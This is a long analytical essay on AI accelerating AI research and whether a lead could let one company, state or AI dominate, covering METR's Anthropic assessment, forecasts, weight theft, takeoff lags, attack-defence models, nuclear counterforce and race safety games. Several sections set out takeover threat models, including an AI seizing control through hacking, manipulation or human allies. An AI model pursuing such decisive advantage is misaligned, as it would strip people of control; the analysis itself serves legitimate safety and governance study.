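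METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that information would help them, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that could leak.

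Anyone who watched only released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

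Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Capability depends on computing power and software, and computing power is growing no faster than before, so software has to improve two to three times as fast. Improving software takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or about four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, sustaining it for months takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

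Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, stresses that working ten times as fast is worth far more than having ten times the staff. Anthropic probably could not have accelerated this much by hiring any number of people, so a rival without comparable AI could not make up the difference that way either.

### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

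All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with AI at roughly that level would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasters get July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement, and mid-2028 by extrapolating staff estimates of their own speed-up. Their main model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other source, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

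METR studied only Anthropic, and the forecast builds on METR's result. The forecast is mainly about when the first company will get there, and it leaves open how far behind the others will be. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

### One scenario with a leader, a follower and a theft

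*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), written by some of the same forecasters, had already described such a theft in detail. In its story, the rivals of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, and each new model speeds it up more. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, gets most of China's new AI chips and help from the country's other developers, but still falls behind because its models are weaker.

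In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. The Chinese developer DeepCent then has the same AI researcher as OpenBrain but fewer chips to run it on, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. By the autumn, DeepCent is about two months behind. By then, OpenBrain's Agent-4 has made algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as humans could alone. At that pace, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of algorithmic progress by humans alone.

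The theft therefore keeps DeepCent only a short time behind OpenBrain but still well behind in ability, because the faster OpenBrain's AI-driven research moves, the sooner the stolen model is out of date.

The AI 2027 scenario is faster than most of its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Davidson and Houlden compared the scenario's intelligence explosion with their own model and gave about a 20% chance that a real one would be faster.

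So far the scenario has been too fast on some measures and too slow on others. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. But by November the AI Futures Project thought that, if METR was right, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

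### Chips and experiments as a brake

The loop may run short of computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI can propose new ones much faster than a company can add chips to test them. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly replace experiments, for instance by choosing better ones. If it can't, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold.

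In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) derives a limit on how much an agent can speed up research by choosing better ideas to test. In the model, an agent picks the best available idea with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *q* of the ideas is useful, each test succeeds with probability *β + (1 − β)q*. An agent that always picks the best idea is therefore at most ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, and comes close to that only when nearly all the ideas are useless. The agent's intelligence doesn't affect how long a test takes. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

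Luuk accepts that this brake is much weaker for purely digital work. AI research is digital, but its largest experiments are training runs that occupy many chips for weeks, so the brake on it is probably of intermediate strength. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the best available reply to this objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

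A shortage of experiments would slow every developer and make success depend more on how many chips a developer has and less on how good its AI is at research. This would help a rival with as many chips as the leader but slightly worse models. It would hurt Chinese developers, who have far fewer chips, so the American lead over China could grow even if no American company pulled away from the others.

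In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a wider set of obstacles. They accept that the loop could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. But they call it a strong assumption that this would last, because frictions in finite systems usually make such growth level off into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows when automated AI research would level off, since it has only just begun.

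If progress follows an S-shaped curve, a gap that the loop has opened will close again as progress slows. If the leader and the follower both slowed to 14 points a year, the gap for the follower that stays seven months behind would shrink from 16 points back to 8. At the flat top of the curve, it would almost disappear.

The loop may also be weaker than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of task a model completes 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace researchers completely. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, because AI that finishes only short tasks can still speed up a whole company if people give it enough of them. METR itself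 is uncertain how well its benchmark results carry over to broader abilities.

### Followers that use the leader's models

A follower doesn't have to build its own AI researcher if the leader sells one. Suppose the leader in the example releases its new model after 114 days, the delay that Cloutier and colleagues estimated for Claude Fable, and the model then speeds up the follower's research as much as the leader's. The gap would grow to about 12 points instead of 16. The lag would eventually fall from seven months to just over five, because the follower would get the speed-up before it could train such a model itself.

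This works only if the leader keeps releasing its best models, but Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects leaders to stop. Preparing a model for the public requires safety filters, legal work and extra training in skills like designing slides, which slows the company's own research. If superintelligence is close, reaching it first is worth far more than a few more months of subscription revenue. Patel thinks developers may also fear a political backlash if each release puts more people out of work.

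A leader that needs the income can still sell its second-best model and keep the best for itself. It could also train the public version to refuse advanced AI research, which Patel thinks might be sensible. OpenAI has already benefited from this kind of head start. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. With Astra's help, OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months.

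### Several loops at once

More than one company has such a loop. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day, according to figures that Liberty quotes. OpenAI's loop has clearly started, but we can't convert this ratio into a speed-up comparable with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

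The public rankings also suggest that Anthropic's rivals have sped up. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, it would have gained about 14 points on the others within a year. But in late October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within two points of one another on Artificial Analysis' index, which uses a different scale from the 14-point estimate. Anthropic also started the period behind OpenAI, so some of its extra progress may have gone into catching up. The rest could be in models it has not released.

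Some of the acceleration in AI progress did not come from AI doing AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, and attributed this to reasoning models. OpenAI's rivals had matched that advance within months.

Slower automated research can set a company back more than a late start. Suppose the leader needs twelve months to get from fully automated research to the limit of what software can do. A rival that starts one month later and works at 80% of the leader's speed needs fifteen months, so it finishes four months behind, three of them because of its slower speed.

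The speeds may be that close among the leading American companies, which have broadly similar models and large supplies of chips. A Chinese developer with a fifth of the leader's chips would be much slower. Under Davidson and Houlden's equations, it could take up to five years to make the progress the leader makes in one, unless it could copy the leader's methods or models.

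## How large a lead would let one developer or state dominate?

A lead in AI brings lasting power only if rivals stay behind long enough for the leader to use it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with the usual time gap between rivals in a race for an important technology.

### Lags in past technology races

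Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The Soviet Union trailed the United States by 49 months in testing an atomic bomb and by 36 months in testing a hydrogen bomb. It led by four months in launching a satellite and by one month in human spaceflight. The two countries developed intercontinental missiles four months apart, and missiles with several separately aimed warheads five years apart. Lags used to be much longer. China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years.

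A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, a slow one lasts years or decades, and a moderate one falls in between. The table compares one takeoff of each kind with three of Bostrom's lags.

| Length of takeoff | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 49 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Leader finishes before rival starts | Leader finishes before rival starts | Leader finishes before rival starts |
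| 1 year | Takeoffs overlap | Takeoffs overlap | Leader finishes before rival starts |
| 10 years | Takeoffs overlap | Takeoffs overlap | Takeoffs overlap |

Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several would very likely go through a slow one together. He thought either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

One project can get far ahead even if takeoffs overlap, because progress may be fastest at the end. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year and the rival is six months behind. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12, and the rival reaches the crossover in month 15.

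With these numbers, a rival must be less than three months behind to reach the crossover before the leader finishes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is almost at that limit. Bostrom also gave a simple equation under which capability doubles in the 7.5 months after the crossover and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. A rival three months behind on the same curve would have grown only eightfold by the time the leader had grown a thousandfold.

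Six cold war projects are a small sample, and all of them needed hardware that takes years to build. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer analogy to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but academics didn't discover them until 1976 and 1978, so a secret lead can last for years even when a rival doesn't need to build hardware to catch up.

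### Would gradual progress keep rivals level?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. That would still be far faster than any growth in history. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build slightly worse AI first, and it would already bring almost as much growth and military power. In a passage that he and Yudkowsky later debated, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence exists, rather than after. On his view, the first superintelligent AI would arrive in a world where other powers already had AI that was nearly as good.

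Christiano argued in Katja Grace's reading group that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest share of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Today's developers start out much bigger, and one that spends $100 billion a year would reach the larger of those sizes with only a hundredfold increase in productivity.

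Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, yet still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world. He argued that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

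A project could build such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it has kept secret. Suppose that each month the world publishes 50 advances, the leader keeps 10 of its own secret, and the runner-up keeps 9. Both benefit equally from the public advances, so after two years the leader is 24 advances ahead.

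Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions like today's. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Weaker projects could pool their secrets against the leader, but he thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo. A successful coalition would also count as one project and might gain the decisive advantage itself.

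He later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He still believed that a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage, but he now saw a strong automatic force against this whenever many projects share in the takeoff.

Suppose a rival is 12 months behind when shared tools make everyone's research ten times as fast. The lead needed to dominate falls from 30 years to 3, but the rival can now cover the missing distance in 1.2 months. The actual lead has shrunk by the same factor, so the leader is no closer to dominating.

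Christiano's view and Kokotajlo's 2019 view therefore differ on one premise, whether a lead measured in calendar time shrinks as progress speeds up. The lead shrinks if the advances that speed up research reach everyone at about the same time, but it can persist if the leader keeps them to itself.

The evidence from AI so far is mixed. Rivals with closed models took 11 to 12 months to match GPT-4 but often only weeks to match the leading models of 2026, which fits Christiano's view. But the average lag of open models did not shrink between late 2025 and May 2026, even though progress had accelerated. The leading companies have also grown more secretive, which is the kind of hoarding that Kokotajlo's toy model requires.

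### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out a more exact condition in their draft paper on the polarity problem, which counts AI systems as the competing powers. Their simplest model has four parameters:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs, once it exists, to start pursuing its goals freely and become able to attack or defend.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the rival's.
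- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the rival needs, after its own takeoff, to protect itself.

The leader strikes after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The rival is safe after the lag, its takeoff time and its defence time. If both takeoffs last equally long, takeoff time cancels out, and the outcome is unipolar when

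*attack time < lag time + defence time*.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought takeoff speed mattered a great deal, but the model holds the other three times fixed. A faster takeoff will probably shorten the attack time if it leaves the leader much stronger while its rival is still months behind.

Suppose the rival is six months behind, and the leader needs two, six or 24 months to turn its better AI into control.

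| Attack time | If defence takes 3 months | If defence takes 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Leader wins with 7 months to spare | Leader wins with 24 months to spare |
| 6 months | Leader wins with 3 months to spare | Leader wins with 20 months to spare |
| 24 months | Rival is safe 15 months before the attack | Leader wins with 2 months to spare |

If the leader takes two months to strike, it does so four months before the rival finishes its takeoff. If it takes six months, it strikes just as the rival becomes able to start on a defence, so only a defence the rival had already built would help. If it takes 24 months, the rival survives if it can protect itself in under 18 months.

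Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attacks will probably be quicker than defences, at least in cyberspace. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker gets in. The defender has the advantage only when it can find nearly all the flaws.

The model can turn guesses about these times into probabilities, but the results vary widely with the guesses. If the lag is probably a matter of months while attack and defence take days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. If the lag averages 15 time units, attack time 30 and defence time 3, the chance is about 0.3%. The inequality helps show where people disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement without a decent estimate of the attack time.

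In the simplest version, the leader always attacks, an attack on an undefended rival always works, and nobody bargains. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider a leader that weighs its chances. If it values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 20 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack when it sees more than a 20% chance of success. If failure would bring devastating retaliation, valued at −1,000, it needs a chance of about 93%.

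The model also assumes that the rival starts building its defence only after its own takeoff, but a state with nuclear weapons already has a defence of sorts. Whether that defence would still work against a leader with superintelligent AI may matter more than whether the state is three or nine months behind.

### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people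 and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress, which would equal the coalition's lead. A six-month lead would be worth only five years. For it to be worth 25 years, progress would have to be about 50 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, partly because superhuman hacking might shut down the other side's forces.

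The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can win battles. It is weaker evidence that such a lead would let a state dominate the world, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left Saddam Hussein's government in power.

A nuclear state that is losing a conventional war can still threaten its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists similar requirements and concludes that a disarming strike becomes feasible if AI makes large space infrastructure much cheaper and speeds up military research.

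Such a strike would have to be almost perfect. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence against about 300 Iranian missiles, of which it reportedly stopped 99%. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities. Similarly, if an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, at least one will survive 63% of the time. The attacker would need 99.9% reliability against each warhead to have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

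A leader would also find it hard to test such a system realistically without revealing it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers that believe, even wrongly, that they might lose their arsenals will move closer to hair-trigger alert. They might also attack or sabotage the leader's AI project before it can build anything.

Most of Aschenbrenner's answers on nuclear weapons require huge numbers of physical objects, which take time to build. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Ding and Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Since robotics has progressed slowly, AI may not speed up the manufacture of these weapons enough in the short term. Ding (2021) argued more generally that power shifts between states when a general-purpose technology spreads through an economy, and that inventing it first matters less.

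The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test because it lasted just over four years and involved the most powerful weapon yet built. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that losing a few more cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its factories to Germany. The second argument seems stronger, since the United States had only a handful of bombs in 1945. Inventing a weapon first gives a state little control until it has built enough of them.

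An AI could avoid having to build factories by using what already exists. Hacking needs only computers, and an AI could also work through human allies. The reading-group participant who believed in an American victory also pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spanish had help from European diseases and large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. If so, the attack time could be much shorter than the time needed to build an army, though still longer than a cyberattack.

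*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether any single level of AI brings victory. If levels of capability were numbered, AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and the frontier would move from 29 to 30 without anyone gaining control. Dominance would then depend on the number of levels between the two sides. If each level takes a month, a leader needs to be 15 months ahead, but if automated research cuts this to three days, six or seven weeks is enough. The objection is therefore strong if progress stays near its present pace, and much weaker if only the leader speeds up.

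A rival can also steal the model. According to *Against racing to AGI*, most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 of a five-level security framework, where only level 5 can stop the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and even overtake the United States by being less careful. He proposes locking down the laboratories early to prevent this. But a thief with fewer chips can have the same model and still fall behind again, as the *AI 2027* scenario illustrated.

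These objections make it unlikely that a leader only a few months ahead could dominate through a conventional arms build-up. It would need a fast method, most plausibly hacking or manipulation, that also neutralised nuclear weapons. With a lead of several years, it could build the factories as well, which makes Aschenbrenner's comparison much more convincing.

### Dominance without force

A leader might also become dominant by growing richer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country ahead in AI could gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising.

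Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. The leader starts at 100 and initially grows at 10% a year, while the follower starts at 80 and initially grows at 8%. After nine years of continuous growth, the leader is at 1,000 and the follower at 286, so the leader has gone from 1.25 times the follower's size to 3.5 times. If both had grown at the same constant rate, the ratio would still be 1.25. Outgrowing the rest of the world combined is harder, because a country with a quarter of world output would have to triple in size relative to all other countries just to match them.

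In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead becomes permanent. He uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which better AI, wider use of it and investment reinforce one another, so that the gap keeps widening and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The leader is then able to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

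The core of his model is a pair of gaps between two blocs. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely their economies use it, both on a logarithmic scale. In slightly simplified notation, once any initial head start has ended and chips are plentiful,

*dx/dt = βz − ax*

*dz/dt = ρx − cz*.

The rates *a* and *c* measure how fast the follower closes each gap by copying and catching up. The leader learns from using AI at a rate *β*, and better AI leads to wider use at a rate *ρ*. If *ac* is greater than *βρ*, the gaps close. If *βρ* is greater, they grow without limit, even though each gap would shrink if the other were zero.

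Suppose *a* and *c* are both 0.14 a year, which would halve either gap in five years if nothing else happened, and the two gaps start out equal. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps still shrink but take 17 years to halve. If both are 0.3, the gaps double about every four years. Because the gaps are logarithmic, doubling one squares the ratio, so a bloc that starts 1.5 times as rich would be 2.25 times as rich after about four years and five times as rich after nine.

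This loop between use and learning can make the leader and follower diverge without an intelligence explosion. An explosion would also be enough, since the gap in quality would then widen by itself. A shortage of chips at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader reinvests its extra income in chips and data centres quickly enough, the shortage then holds back the follower, which can't afford to keep up. When chips are plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

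Sytsma simulated thousands of parameter combinations, because nobody knows the true values. In some, the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into an extreme one. A follower that acted early did much better than one that waited until the gap was large. Late action could still delay or prevent dominance that came from use and reinvestment, but it rarely worked against an intelligence explosion.

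The model favours the leader by assuming that AI can replace all human labour, that it works reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. According to RAND's online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the model also has only two blocs, with no third parties or alliances, and covers income but not military power. A country that was visibly outgrowing everyone would probably face tariffs and embargoes long before it was a hundred times as rich. Forethought also leaves out the possibility that other countries intervene by force.

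In the model, a follower could also win if its economy uses AI more widely than the leader's, because *z* is then negative and the follower learns faster from use. This fits well with Osaji's account of China's strategy, which emphasizes cheap and open AI that spreads everywhere. A state behind at the frontier could therefore still gain ground economically, as long as the leader's best models don't improve too quickly.

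### A company's lead and a state's lead

A company's lead over its rivals can be very different in size from its country's lead over other countries. In late October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost level, so none of them could dominate the others, while the United States was months ahead of China. If one of the three pulled ahead by six months, the balance among companies would change completely, but the American lead over China would grow only by however much that company had improved on the previous best model.

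Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. Scientists and engineers designed the bomb, but the military controlled it and answered to an elected government. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. Christiano similarly argued in the reading group that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's.

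A company that wanted to rule would therefore have to defeat its own government before any foreign one. Its data centres stand on that government's territory, and officials could cut off their power within hours. By the earlier inequality, the company's attack would have to take less time than its government needs to notice the danger and act. Secret internal models make this easier, and so would a military that already depended on the company's AI. Officials may also not believe the warnings. Roosevelt remained sceptical that an atomic bomb would work even after the Manhattan Project had reached full scale.

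A government takeover could lengthen the national lead. If Washington pooled the chips of three equally large companies, the resulting project would have three times the computing power of each. Under the earlier lag formula, with the same growth rates, this would put a foreign follower about five months further behind. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some researchers would leave and the companies would no longer compete with one another.

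Whoever gains control might still decline to use the advantage, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom listed several reasons why human groups hold back, including the cost of conquest, fear of failure and distrust among the conspirators. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25, so each of the 60 has a reason to keep to the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent would lack this reason because it would have no fellow conspirators who could exclude it.

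## Does a close race make developers less careful?

A developer can use a lead to improve safety as well as to gain power. If it is far enough ahead, it can pause improvements to its best model, test it thoroughly, fix what it finds and still finish first. Aschenbrenner used this as an argument for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his view that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) during the intelligence explosion.

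A lead of weeks leaves little time for extra safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The leading American companies are usually only weeks or a few months apart, so none of them could pause for a year without losing its lead.

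A company also can't do all of this work early. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers had little to study. The most useful safety work therefore comes late in a company's race, when a delay would hurt it most.

If AI did safety research too, a developer could get more of it done during a short lead. At ten times today's speed, six weeks of alignment research would accomplish more than a year does now. But people would then have to rely on the systems they were trying to check.

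### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

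Every team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping slightly more than a tenth of its precautions.

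Suppose two teams know their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, its score would be 0.4. The rival could beat that with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.8 to the rival, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The rival would therefore cut corners, so the leader has to cut some first to stay ahead.

The leader can stop at a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 1.0. To beat that, the rival would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Accepting defeat is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the rival gives up and the leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same lead of 0.2 would give an 80%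 chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.5 would be enough for complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. In each case they looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

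| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because each team has less to lose by cutting safety. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by *1/μ* percentage points, and each of those is worth *s · e* to it. The cut hurts only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of *1/n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s = μ/(en)*. With five teams, each expects to lose four times out of five, so it gives up little by being reckless. When capabilities are public, extra teams also shrink the leader's advantage. The best team's average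 lead over the second is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Knowledge adds danger because teams can use it to tell when the race is close. Two teams that don't know how close they are both take full precautions, since an average race isn't close enough to justify the risk. If they learn that they are nearly level, they start cutting precautions.

Neither result always holds. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When both enmity and *μ* are low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

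AI developers in 2026 are somewhere between the second and third cases. They can compare one another's released models on dozens of benchmarks, but not their unreleased ones. Under this model, public rankings might make the race more dangerous. That seems a poor reason to stop measuring, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and never negotiates. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy gets in the way of the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

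### When would a leader or a laggard pause?

That model assumes that nobody thinks a disaster is worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and gets a more hopeful answer. It considers two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Since a state that pauses can still win, "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop.

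The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap *Δ* is the front-runner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost *C* is how bad losing control would be, compared with a value of 1 for a safe win.
- The uncertainty *σ* reflects how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. When it is high, a given gap says less about who will win.

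If both states race or both pause, the front-runner wins with probability *1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))*. Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. Write *r* for the 15% risk, and *q* for a state's own chance of losing when both act alike. A state does better to join a rival's pause if

*C ≥ (W/r)(1 − exp(−r/σ))q − 1*,

and to pause even while its rival races if

*C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(exp(r/σ) − 1)q − 1*.

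For two well-informed enemies, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the threshold for joining a pause is about *5.2q − 1* and the threshold for pausing alone is about *19.7q − 1*. Equal states each have *q* = 0.5, so either would join a pause if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but would pause alone only if it were more than 8.9 times as bad.

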